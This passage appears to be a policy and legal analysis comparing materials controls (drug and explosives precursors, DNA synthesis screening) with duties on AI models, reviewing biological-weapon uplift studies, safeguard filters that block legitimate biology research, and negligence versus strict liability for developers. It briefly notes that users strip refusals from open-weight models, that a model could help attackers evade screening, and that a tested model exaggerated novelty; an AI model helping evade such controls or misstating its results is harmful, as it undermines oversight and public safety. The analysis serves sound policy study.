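Controls worked better near the top of the supply chain. Both company closures had an effect, compared with 5 of the 10 wholesale controls and 7 of the 25 retail controls. Large producers don't buy their ingredients from pharmacies, so limits on pharmacy sales don't affect them.

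This tally is only a rough guide. The review counts the 1995 closure and a federal law that took effect the same year as two successes, but studies of each found that methamphetamine arrests in California fell by about half, so they were probably measuring much the same event. In seven of the 26 studies, there was also a high risk that something other than the control had influenced the results.

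The cocaine result is the hardest to accept. If an American rule on one chemical reduced cocaine production in South America, cocaine should also have become scarcer in the other countries that South America supplies. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that researchers check whether it did. They also found no study of fentanyl or other synthetic opioids that met their standards. This is a serious gap, because synthetic opioids are now the main reason governments give for tightening precursor controls.

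### Displacement

Drug makers respond to a control by finding another supplier or another chemical. The American limits on cold medicine led to a large-scale shift to other suppliers. The economists Freylejer and Orr, whose work Giommoni and colleagues summarise, estimated that precursor controls more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States. Imports then rose from around 60% of the market to between 75% and 85% in the areas nearest the Mexican border, which cut the controls' effect on prices by 62% to 83%. Giommoni and colleagues call the remaining price increases minimal, but their own table lists them as 30% to 55%. Those figures conflict with Dobkin and colleagues' finding that prices did not rise.

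Displacement can also change who runs the market. The Czech Republic had many small methamphetamine producers when it restricted sales of medicines in 2009. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) found no clear fall in arrests or non-fatal poisonings, but organised crime groups became more involved. The new groups brought in precursors from neighbouring countries with weaker rules.

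American methamphetamine makers have repeatedly exploited gaps in the controls on precursors. The first federal controls covered ephedrine and pseudoephedrine only as bulk powder, so producers turned to tablets. Congress restricted some tablets in 1993 and more in 1996, but it exempted blister packs and kept that exemption when it lowered the sales thresholds in 2000. Dobkin and colleagues write that each federal law pushed producers towards whatever was still unregulated. By 2004 they were using ordinary cold medicine, which the states and then Congress also restricted.

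Synthetic drugs are especially hard to control through their precursors because, as Midgette and Reuter (2024) point out, makers can choose among many substitutes. Makers of heroin and cocaine have fewer options, which may explain why controls on their precursors had longer effects. The 2006 cocaine rule covered a direct substitute for a chemical already controlled, and American production and exports of that substitute had surged in the preceding years. Adding a substitute to the list can therefore work, at least when there are few others.

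Designer precursors let producers get round the list, and the European Commission cites the rapid increase in these precursors as a reason for its proposed ban. The proposal would also merge two regulations into one that officials could adapt more easily to changes in the drug market, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

Such a ban should affect honest buyers very little, because a chemical invented to evade a drug law has no ordinary customers. For the same reason, the chemical would fail even the generous test in *Sony*.

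### Did the European explosives rules work?

The EU's first regulation on explosives precursors applied from September 2014. The European Commission published its evaluation in the *Impact Assessment* (2018) that supported the stricter regulation now in force. The evaluation concluded that the rules had reduced public access to these chemicals and helped prevent attacks, but the Commission had little data to measure either effect.

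Twelve national authorities, about 70% of those that submitted assessments, said the availability of explosives precursors had clearly fallen. One country reported that police cases involving them had dropped by a third. Across the EU, people applied for fewer than 1,000 licences to buy restricted products, and officials granted fewer than 500. This suggests most hobbyists found a weaker product or a substitute, though some may not have known they needed a licence.

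The strongest evidence that controls on chemical precursors have worked is a single case from 2015. A German shop reported a suspicious purchase by a customer who had used a false identity, and the report helped the police stop a planned attack on a bicycle race in Frankfurt. The duty to report helped to catch him even though the restriction on sales had not stopped him.

Other attackers still obtained the materials they needed. Bombings with homemade explosives killed at least 195 people and injured more than 1,000 between November 2015 and May 2017. Some attackers had bought restricted chemicals by falsely claiming to be professionals, and restricted products were still on sale online. The current regulation therefore requires sellers to check customers who claim to be professionals, and it also places duties on online marketplaces.

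The rise in bombing deaths after the first regulation does not show that it failed, because terrorist groups were more active in Europe in those years and nobody knows how many bombs they would have built without the rules. The case that it worked is no stronger, because much of the evidence came from the officials and businesses that had to apply the regulation. A survey sent to 273 businesses and associations got 24 replies.

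The evaluation estimated that the rules cost companies between €4.6 million and €29.9 million a year, mainly for staff training. One recent attack had cost more than €100 million. Preventing one such attack would offset companies' costs for about three years at the higher estimate, or about 22 years at the lower one. This calculation leaves out the cost to governments and customers, but it shows why a control on rare attacks can be worthwhile even when nobody can detect its effect in the statistics.

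The European Commission held a public consultation on the current regulation between March and June 2025, as part of a new evaluation. In mid-2026 its website still listed the evaluation as under way.

### Would such a control stop one attacker?

A drug market can recover even if only a few people find a new source of precursors, because they can supply everyone else. A person planning an attack alone has no such market. If his supplier refuses him, he has to solve the problem himself, and each new attempt gives someone another chance to report him. A four-month delay hardly matters to the drug trade over a decade, but it could be long enough for the police to find him or for him to give up.

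The fall in small methamphetamine laboratories offers some evidence that controls on materials could hinder lone attackers. The laboratories' operators were mostly amateurs who depended on shops, as a lone attacker might. But many of them could stop making the drug and buy it from a dealer. An attacker usually can't buy the weapon he is trying to make, so he has more reason to keep trying. He may also need only a small amount of material, once, whereas a drug maker needs a steady supply.

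The drug studies can't show whether precursor controls prevent mass-casualty attacks, because they rely on prices, admissions and arrests across thousands of people, and no comparable numbers exist for such attacks. A control that stopped four out of five attackers would seem completely successful until one got through, and would then seem to have failed. States and well-funded groups can also get around controls by setting up companies or making their own precursors.

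### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A scientist who needs a piece of DNA can send its sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, medicines and better crops. Someone could also order DNA to try to make a dangerous pathogen or toxin, so many suppliers screen the order and the customer.

Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. A specialist usually reviews any match, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. The supplier also checks who the customer is, whether their institution exists, and whether the order fits their work. If a match is worrying, the supplier should ask more questions, and can refuse the order or report it.

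The customer checks closely resemble those in precursor law, but the order check has no real equivalent there. A drum of solvent looks the same whether it is going to a paint factory or a drug laboratory. A DNA sequence is much more specific, so a supplier can often tell an alarming order from a routine one before asking the customer anything, and most customers need never notice the check.

Federal law already contains other parts of a control system for biology. Possessing a biological agent or toxin is a crime unless a peaceful purpose reasonably justifies its type and quantity. This test closely resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion. Laboratories must also register before they can hold pathogens and toxins that the government lists as especially dangerous. Screening adds a check at the point of sale.

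American rules on screening have relied on guidance and research funding. The Department of Health and Human Services published voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2010 and revised it in 2023. In April 2024 the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from companies that attested to following the screening rules.

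That condition was due to start in late April 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a replacement. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended keeping a purchasing condition and enforcing it instead of trusting suppliers' attestations. Even a strict funding condition does not bind privately funded buyers, or suppliers willing to forgo federally funded customers.

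The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026, would close that gap by having the Commerce Department write binding rules for suppliers. It would put the duty on the seller, as precursor law generally does, instead of in the buyer's funding agreement.

Britain published its own screening guidance in October 2024. It covers suppliers, their customers and the makers of benchtop machines, but is voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. Like the explosives regulation, the act would put duties on sellers throughout the EU, so a buyer could not avoid the rules by ordering from another member country.

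Screening can miss dangerous orders, and it does nothing about suppliers that don't take part.

### Should the law control materials and leave models alone?

An attacker who gets instructions from an AI model still needs biological material, equipment and somewhere to work before they can infect anyone. One response to the danger is therefore to regulate those things instead of models.

The best argument for controlling materials is that the controls work wherever the attacker got his information. A DNA supplier can refuse an order from someone who used an American chatbot, an open-weight model from China or a university library. A duty on American AI developers affects only the chatbot, and its value falls as open models improve. Materials controls also interfere less with legitimate science. A model that refuses questions about viruses frustrates students and vaccine researchers, while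 a well-designed screening system stops very few of their orders.

Existing law mostly follows this pattern. Sellers of explosives precursors have routine duties, but publishers of chemistry textbooks do not. Teaching someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction is a crime under US law only if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent crime or knows that the particular student plans one. Wang and colleagues would similarly regulate uses and effects instead of the model.

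The main reply is that the materials controls are incomplete. A supplier that screens voluntarily can stop, and a customer it refuses can go to a supplier that doesn't screen. The chemical evidence also shows that lists of controlled chemicals become outdated and that some buyers lie about their profession. Until governments close these gaps, relying on materials controls alone is risky when an attack might kill a very large number of people.

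Regulators can also combine materials controls with duties on models, and the benefit depends on whether the two catch different people. Suppose screening by DNA suppliers stops eight attempts in ten, and a model's safeguards would stop half of all attempts. If the two fail independently, only one attempt in ten gets past both. But if the safeguards stop only careless people whom screening would have caught anyway, they add almost nothing.

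There is some reason to think that controls on AI models would add to the protection that controls on materials provide. A DNA supplier sees an order but may know little about why the customer placed it, while a company that offers remote access to a model may see weeks of questions before anyone orders anything. If a law left models unregulated, a capable model might also help a user get past the controls on materials, which would make screening less effective than it is against someone working alone.

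Compulsory DNA screening is more urgent than duties on models. It would help wherever an attacker got their information, including from models that developers have already released and can't recall, and it would place little burden on honest customers. The case for adding duties on models is stronger if models give substantial help with the parts of the work that no supplier sees.

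## How much do AI models help people towards biological weapons?

Controls on AI models can prevent a biological attack only if the models give attackers help that they couldn't easily get elsewhere. In trials with models from mid-2025, novices answered hard biology questions much better with a model than with the internet alone, but they were no more likely to complete a series of laboratory tasks. Newer models are more capable. Anthropic now treats several of its models as able to give significant help with known biological weapons to people with basic technical training. It bases this judgement largely on tests it runs itself.

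### How do researchers measure uplift?

Researchers usually give one group of people a model and another group only ordinary resources, such as a search engine, and compare how well they do. The second group is needed because much biology is already in textbooks and online videos. If a novice completes a task with a model, that is evidence of uplift only if similar novices tend to fail without one.

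Researchers can't ask anyone to make a weapon, so they use safer tasks, each of which leaves something out. Questions with known answers are quick to mark, but they don't test practical skill. A written attack plan covers the whole project, but nobody carries it out, so experts have to estimate whether it would work. Harmless laboratory work does test practical skill, but the researchers provide a working laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

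### Trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they attempted five harmless tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and gave the other 76 only the internet. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks or which materials to use, and the staff who marked the results didn't know who had used a model. The funders, which included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, advised on the design but had no authority over it.

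Four people with access to AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without access (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

There were some signs that the models helped. On one core task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and they finished it about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the people with models also reached the step. Combining the results for all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They turned to this analysis after the trial produced so few completions, so it deserves less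 weight than the comparison they had planned.

The models made a much larger difference to biology work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues had ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answer biology questions over two months, with models for some questions and only the internet for others. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

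Participants were on average 4.16 times as accurate with models (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That average is hard to reconcile with the paper's most extreme result, a roughly fourfold gain on one test. The 4.16 may be a ratio of odds. For example, a rise from 20% to 51% of answers correct multiplies the odds by about four but the accuracy by only two and a half, which would still be a large improvement.

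Biology experts had taken four of the same tests, and the novices with models beat them on three. The experts could use the internet but not models, and they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have lowered their scores.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which 527 people with limited training wrote attack plans. About 140 of them worked on biological plans, and the rest on chemical, radiological or nuclear ones. One group wrote plans with a model that Amazon had not yet released, and another used only public tools such as a search engine. A third group wrote plans without the model and later revised them with its help. The biological scenario involved a lone attacker with $7,500 who aimed to cause at least 100 casualties. Experts scored the plans without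 knowing which had involved the model.

Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biology, which showed the least uplift of the four fields. They did find material uplift for radiological weapons. In response, Amazon retrained the model and updated its content filters, and the model no longer crossed the threshold in a repeat test.

### Why do the results differ?

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
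|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Harmless laboratory work | Questions and coding tasks | Written attack plans |
| **Users** | Laboratory novices, mostly undergraduates | Biology novices, some with experience of testing models | People with some coursework in the field but no degree in it |
| **Models** | Leading models of mid-2025 | Leading models of mid-2025 | One unreleased Amazon model |
| **Result in biology** | No detectable difference in completing the core tasks | About a fourfold improvement | No material uplift |

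The difference in tasks is a better explanation for why the first two studies disagree than the age of the models, because both studies gave participants OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A novice can do well on a written test by repeating the model's answers, but in a laboratory they also have to handle the equipment properly and notice when something has gone wrong. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what a competent person does with their hands.

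The models also made mistakes that novices couldn't catch. On one of the harder laboratory tasks, people with models requested their materials sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

The users' skill matters too. In the on-screen study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so some novices must have ignored or wrongly changed correct answers. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained scientists can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. If so, trials with novices may be weak evidence of how much a model would help a competent biologist who wanted to do harm.

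The two desk-based studies may disagree for several reasons. Models do better on questions with a right answer than on whole plans, which can fail because of one weak part. Amazon also set a strict test. It counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. Finally, Amazon tested a different model, so a difference in ability may be part of the explanation.

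Earlier uplift studies were smaller, with as few as eight to ten participants, according to Zhang and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues report that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared 15 teams planning biological attacks and found no significant difference between those with a model and those without. But RAND used models from the summer of 2023. Anthropic later ran trials for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and found notable uplift on tasks about acquiring biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues write that this result contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

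### What have developers found in newer models?

Anthropic divides the danger into two categories. CB-1 covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make, obtain or use known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers models that could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work, which might lead to new kinds of weapon. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique of the company's tests, Anthropic already treats several models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as meeting the CB-1 description. Its newer assessments therefore concentrate on CB-2.

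The evidence behind the CB-1 judgement has been less clear-cut than the label. In April 2026, Anthropic tested how well Claude Mythos Preview helped people write laboratory protocols. *Section 2*, a summary of the company's report on that model, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures with the new model and 6.6 with an older one. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The comparison shows how much the new model improved on the older one, but not how much it helps people beyond what they could do with ordinary resources.

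In June, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 could not replace human expertise in developing these weapons. But according to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model to develop them. That month Anthropic also judged, with some uncertainty, that its less capable Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who otherwise lacked the ability.

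By August the company sounded more certain. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic stated that Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning capabilities unavailable elsewhere. It added that the model outperformed experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The announcement contains no figures for the uplift, so readers can't tell how much the change reflects new evidence and how much a more cautious reading of the old evidence.

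The newest assessment is of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the model's system card, the developer's report on its safety tests. Sixteen people used the model on a biological scenario and another sixteen on one about rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In the biological scenario, 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model.

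The results were weak. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often exaggerated how novel an idea was or cited research only superficially related to the problem. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

The estimates of time saved are also less reliable than a comparison with people who had no model would be. In the 2025 laboratory trial, participants without models became more convinced over the eight weeks that a model would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced. Specialists may judge their own work better than novices do, but the figure of 15 days is still an estimate rather than a measurement.

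Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision on CB-2 but complains that the company has not explained what result would have changed it. *Review of the CB Risk Determination* makes a related complaint about Mythos 5.1 and calls for Anthropic to test more people, develop new tests with outside organisations and commission independent assessments. As far as the reviewers knew, the company had last added an automated test for CB-2 in May 2026, several models earlier. Anthropic can also change the threshold itself. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its safety policy.

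OpenAI has also acted before it had proof. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the safety report on a model that can operate a web browser, says the company treated the model as having "High capability" in biology and chemistry and activated the corresponding safeguards, although it acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence of meaningful help. A company's rating may therefore be a precaution, and a court or agency that treated it as an admission that the model gives such help would discourage companies from being cautious. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives the more recent GPT-6 Astra a higher rating, "Critical", but for cybersecurity.

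### How much legitimate work do safeguards block?

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked it from answering almost all biology questions and passed them to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The company expected this to frustrate doctors, students and researchers, but preferred it to delaying the whole release by weeks or months while it built a more precise filter.

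In August Anthropic narrowed the filter, and transfers of biology questions to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests. The figure doesn't show what share of legitimate questions the filter still catches. People asking about their symptoms or laboratory results benefited most, and clinicians could also get more help. But Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, because the filter still transferred questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design.

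Research on a disease can look much like research on a weapon. To make a live vaccine, for instance, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. A filter that checks only the question may be unable to distinguish the two kinds of research, however well its designers train it.

Human investigators have the same difficulty. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). Anthropic stopped the work but could not determine whether its purpose was legitimate, according to *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (Slashdot, 2026). *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) adds that the company had put stronger safeguards on this kind of research in its latest models. All five cases may have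 been honest research, so they are poor evidence of how often people misuse models. They do show that trained scientists are among the people worth watching, though most of the published trials exclude them.

One way round the problem is to check the user as well as the question. Fable 5.2 still sends flagged biology questions to Opus 5, but researchers can apply to a verification programme for less restrictive access, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Approved organisations in biomedical research can use Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. The weakness of this method is that people can lie about their work, as some bombers did when they claimed to be professionals under Europe's explosives rules.

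Safeguards on earlier models seem to have done little to stop people from getting dual-use information. In the on-screen study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting it from the models of mid-2025. Fable 5's much broader filter came later, and no comparable trial has tested the newer safeguards on ordinary users.

### What about open-weight models?

These filters and identity checks don't apply to a downloaded model, and a skilled user can remove its trained refusals. Uplift from an open-weight model therefore depends mainly on what the model can do.

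If the best open models are only several months behind the proprietary frontier, as the 2026 Singapore Consensus says, anyone can now download a model at least as capable as those in the 2025 laboratory trial. The researchers let participants use the models without safety classifiers, which put them in a similar position to someone running an open-weight model today. The trial's modest results are therefore some evidence of what a novice could do with a downloaded model, but they probably understate it because open models have continued to improve.

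The same gap limits how long Fable 5's safeguards can offer protection. Anthropic released that model in June 2026 and believes it could give significant uplift. If open models are six months behind, for example, one with similar abilities would appear around the end of the year. The gap could be longer in biology than in general ability, particularly if developers filter dangerous material out of their training data.

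### What has nobody measured?

No trial has measured a person's chance of completing every step of an attack. In the laboratory trial, which came closest, more than two thirds of the people with models succeeded at one core task, but only about one in twenty completed all three. Hong and colleagues had also simplified some of the work and left out setting up a laboratory and obtaining materials, a stage at which a DNA supplier's screening might stop an attacker. On the other hand, a determined attacker could work for longer than the trial's eight weeks, or with other people.

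Expert estimates fill the gap poorly. In the Amazon study, expert panels rated model-assisted biological plans, and the lowest panel averages were a 7% chance of delivering a weapon and a 2.6% chance of causing the intended casualties. But experts can be badly wrong about novices. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the people without models and 27% of those with them would complete the core tasks. These forecasts were almost twice the actual success rate for the first group and about five times the actual rate for the second.

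The number of people who would try is even less certain. Trials measure what recruited participants can do, so they can't show how many people want to commit mass murder. Anthropic cites an assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Those states already employ experts, so the novice trials hardly apply to them. For individuals and small groups, past attempts are an uncertain guide, since some people may have held back only because they thought they lacked the skill. A model that made the work look easier could increase the number of attempts even if it barely improved each attempt's chance of success.

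## How do the tests come out when misuse is rare and severe?

Much about biological attacks is still unmeasured, so any calculation of the danger has to start from invented numbers. This example uses them to show which facts matter under each legal test.

### A billion users and ten attackers

Suppose a model has a billion users, and ten of them attempt mass murder each year. The model raises each attacker's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. A successful attack kills 100,000 people.

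Expected deaths are the average number of deaths a year over many years. Without the model, they are 100 a year (10 × 1/10,000 × 100,000). With it, they are 600, so the model adds 500 a year, even though 99.999999% of its users are lawful.

In most years nobody would die. The ten attackers together have about a 0.6% chance of success in any one year, so an attack would succeed about once every 167 years. A regulator who waited for evidence of deaths would probably wait for decades, and then a single attack would kill 100,000 people.

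The result depends heavily on the number of attempts and on the uplift, as the added deaths per year show:

| Added chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt a year | 10 attempts a year | 100 attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5 in 10,000** | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| **5 in 10,000** | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| **50 in 10,000** | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |

The highest figure is 10,000 times the lowest, and the existing evidence does little to narrow the range. Suppose an attack took five steps and the model made success at each step 1.4 times as likely, the central estimate from Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. The attacker's overall chance of success would be multiplied by about 5.4, close to the sixfold rise in the example. But the low end of the trial's range would cut that chance by almost four fifths, and the high end would multiply it by more than 120.

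If the model also tempted ten more people to try, it would add 1,100 expected deaths a year instead of 500.

None of this affects the staple-article test. A court would ask whether the model had substantial lawful uses, and in every cell of the table more than 99.9999% of users use it lawfully. The test doesn't consider how severe the misuse is, so the answer would be the same if the ten wrongdoers wanted to copy films. Even Justice Ginsburg's stricter approach in *Grokster*, which compared the numbers of lawful and unlawful uses, would easily protect this developer.

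Copyright courts can reasonably ignore severity because each illegal copy of a song does limited and roughly equal damage. The share of unlawful uses is therefore a fair guide to the total harm. That share is misleading in the example, where ten people in a billion account for all the harm.

### What would a careful developer do?

Severity counts in the law of negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was ashore. A person who omits a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

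Suppose a safeguard would halve the model's added risk, preventing 250 expected deaths a year. At $10 million a life, close to the figures US agencies use to assess safety rules, that is worth $2.5 billion a year. The safeguard would also deny 100,000 legitimate researchers help worth $5,000 a year each, a total loss of $500 million a year. Because the benefit exceeds the loss, the developer would be negligent to leave the safeguard out.

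The safeguard would have to prevent 50 deaths a year to break even, so the model would have to add at least 100 deaths a year without it. In three of the nine combinations in the table, the model adds fewer than that, and a careful developer could release it without the safeguard.

The loss to researchers and the number of attackers are both guesses. If the blocked work would have produced a treatment that saved 300 people a year, the safeguard would lead to more deaths than it prevented. Hand's formula includes those deaths even though the patients never used the model.

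A court can also apply the formula to each additional precaution. Suppose the developer verifies researchers and gives most of them their access back, which reduces the total cost to $150 million. A few attackers lie about their jobs, so the safeguard prevents 240 deaths instead of 250. Refusing everyone would cost another $350 million and prevent ten more deaths, valued at $100 million, so a careful developer would verify researchers instead.

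Juries seldom do this arithmetic. California's standard instruction, which the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan quotes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, tells them to decide how "a reasonably careful person" would have acted. The factors in the formula should matter to that decision, but a jury might well be more horrified by a mass murder, or more forgiving of a useful product, than the formula would justify.

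### Negligence or strict liability?

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the harm its model caused, no matter how careful the developer had been. Ramakrishnan defends negligence against this alternative, mainly because developers keep only part of the benefit their models produce. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet. If the developer had to pay for every such theft, it would have a reason to make the model worse at teaching, even though nearly all its users were honest.

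Supporters of strict liability reply that governments could subsidise AI's wider benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would leave a developer with the same incentive to refuse risky questions, because it would receive the subsidy whether or not it answered, and refusing would still save it from possible liability. A subsidy precise enough to reward the right answers would be very hard to run.

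A narrower proposal would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens without human help. Courts have generally refused to apply this kind of liability to sellers of dangerous things, as opposed to their users. Under the American Law Institute's most recent restatement of tort law, an activity in common use cannot qualify as abnormally dangerous, so the argument for strict liability would weaken as more companies built capable models. A legislature could remove both obstacles.

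Ramakrishnan also objects that courts could not decide which capabilities are abnormally dangerous without the same weighing of risks and benefits that negligence requires. His example is hacking, where finding a flaw in software helps the defender as well as the attacker. The objection is weaker for biological weapons because, although vaccine research overlaps with weapons research, very few people have a lawful need for a complete plan of attack.

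Gabriel Weil thinks strict liability would close a gap in negligence law. In his view, courts deciding negligence ask only whether a developer took the right precautions, so they cannot hold it liable if no known precaution would have worked. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous model can itself be negligent. Courts have held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

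He is probably right about the law, but in the worked example this would not help the victims much. The model's 500 added deaths cost $5 billion a year. If each of its billion users gained $10 a year from it, the benefits would total $10 billion, so releasing it would be reasonable even if no safeguard existed. Under strict liability, the developer would still owe compensation.

A third option is products liability, which applies special rules to defective goods but covers only products sold or distributed commercially. Ramakrishnan points out that it would therefore not cover a thief who stole a model's weights, a dangerous model a company used only internally, or, probably, a model a developer published for free with no commercial motive. Negligence covers all three cases.

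### Why might damages fail to deter?

If each life is valued at $10 million, one successful attack in the example does $1 trillion of harm. Ramakrishnan expects some disasters to bankrupt even the richest developers, and a company cannot pay more in damages than it has. Suppose the developer has $100 billion. The safeguard reduces the annual chance of a successful attack by a quarter of a percentage point, which saves society an average of $2.5 billion a year but saves the developer only $250 million a year in damages. If the safeguard would cost the developer more than that in lost sales, the threat of damages would not be enough to make it install the safeguard.

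Ramakrishnan argues that negligence deals with this problem better than strict liability, because a careful developer pays nothing. In his illustration, a company with $5 billion in assets might cause $200 billion of harm, and it can choose among three levels of safety. The last two columns below add the cost of each level to the expected loss:

| Safety level | Cost | Remaining risk | Company's total if liable | Society's total |
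|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic** | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| **Advanced** | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| **Comprehensive** | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the company would choose the basic level, the worst of the three for society. Under negligence, if courts required the advanced level, the company could escape liability by spending $50 million, less than the $60 million total for the basic level. Ramakrishnan's figures don't support his claim that the company would also have a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive level. If courts required that level, complying would cost $200 million, while ignoring the requirement and risking bankruptcy would still cost $60 million. The company would need about $30 billion in assets for complying to be its cheapest choice.

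The leading developers have more than $5 billion at stake, and they also care about their reputations. But Ramakrishnan warns that a company awaiting a huge judgment could take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, since it would have little left to lose.

Insurance normally helps with losses too large for one company, but it may not be available on this scale. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Its existing policies may not provide "sufficient coverage" either (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Insurers have been withdrawing from AI risks more generally (Allen, 2026, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*).

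*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) suggests that frontier developers insure one another through a mutual insurer that would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Each company would have a financial reason to object to a rival's carelessness. But a fund supported by a few AI companies could hardly pay $1 trillion, so the insurer's main value would be in supervision.

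Causation is another obstacle. Victims normally have to show that the developer's carelessness, and not just its model, more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose an attacker used the model and succeeded. His chance of success was 6 in 10,000 with the model and 1 in 10,000 without it, so the probability that he needed it is five in six, or 83%. But the safeguard that the developer carelessly left out would have reduced his chance only to 3.5 in 10,000. The probability that it would have stopped him is therefore 2.5 in 6, or about 42%, which is less than victims normally have to show.

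If those odds were the only evidence, the victims would lose every time, even though the developer had carelessly omitted a safeguard that would prevent 250 expected deaths a year. Strict liability would avoid this result, because the victims would only have to show that the model made the difference. Strict liability would not help, though, if the model less than doubled an attacker's chance. A model that raised the chance from 1 to 1.9 in 10,000 would add 90 expected deaths a year, but no victim could show that it had probably made the difference.

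Judges sometimes relax the rule. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Victims in the example could use this argument to reach a jury. Courts also relaxed causation rules for people with cancers caused by asbestos, who often could not prove which company's product had made them ill.

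The victims would also have to identify the model the attacker used. A company that offers remote access may have logs of the attacker's questions, but an open-weight developer probably has none. Ramakrishnan observes that this gives developers a reason to release open weights, the riskier option. But under negligence, doing so without good reason counts against the developer, which partly offsets the advantage.

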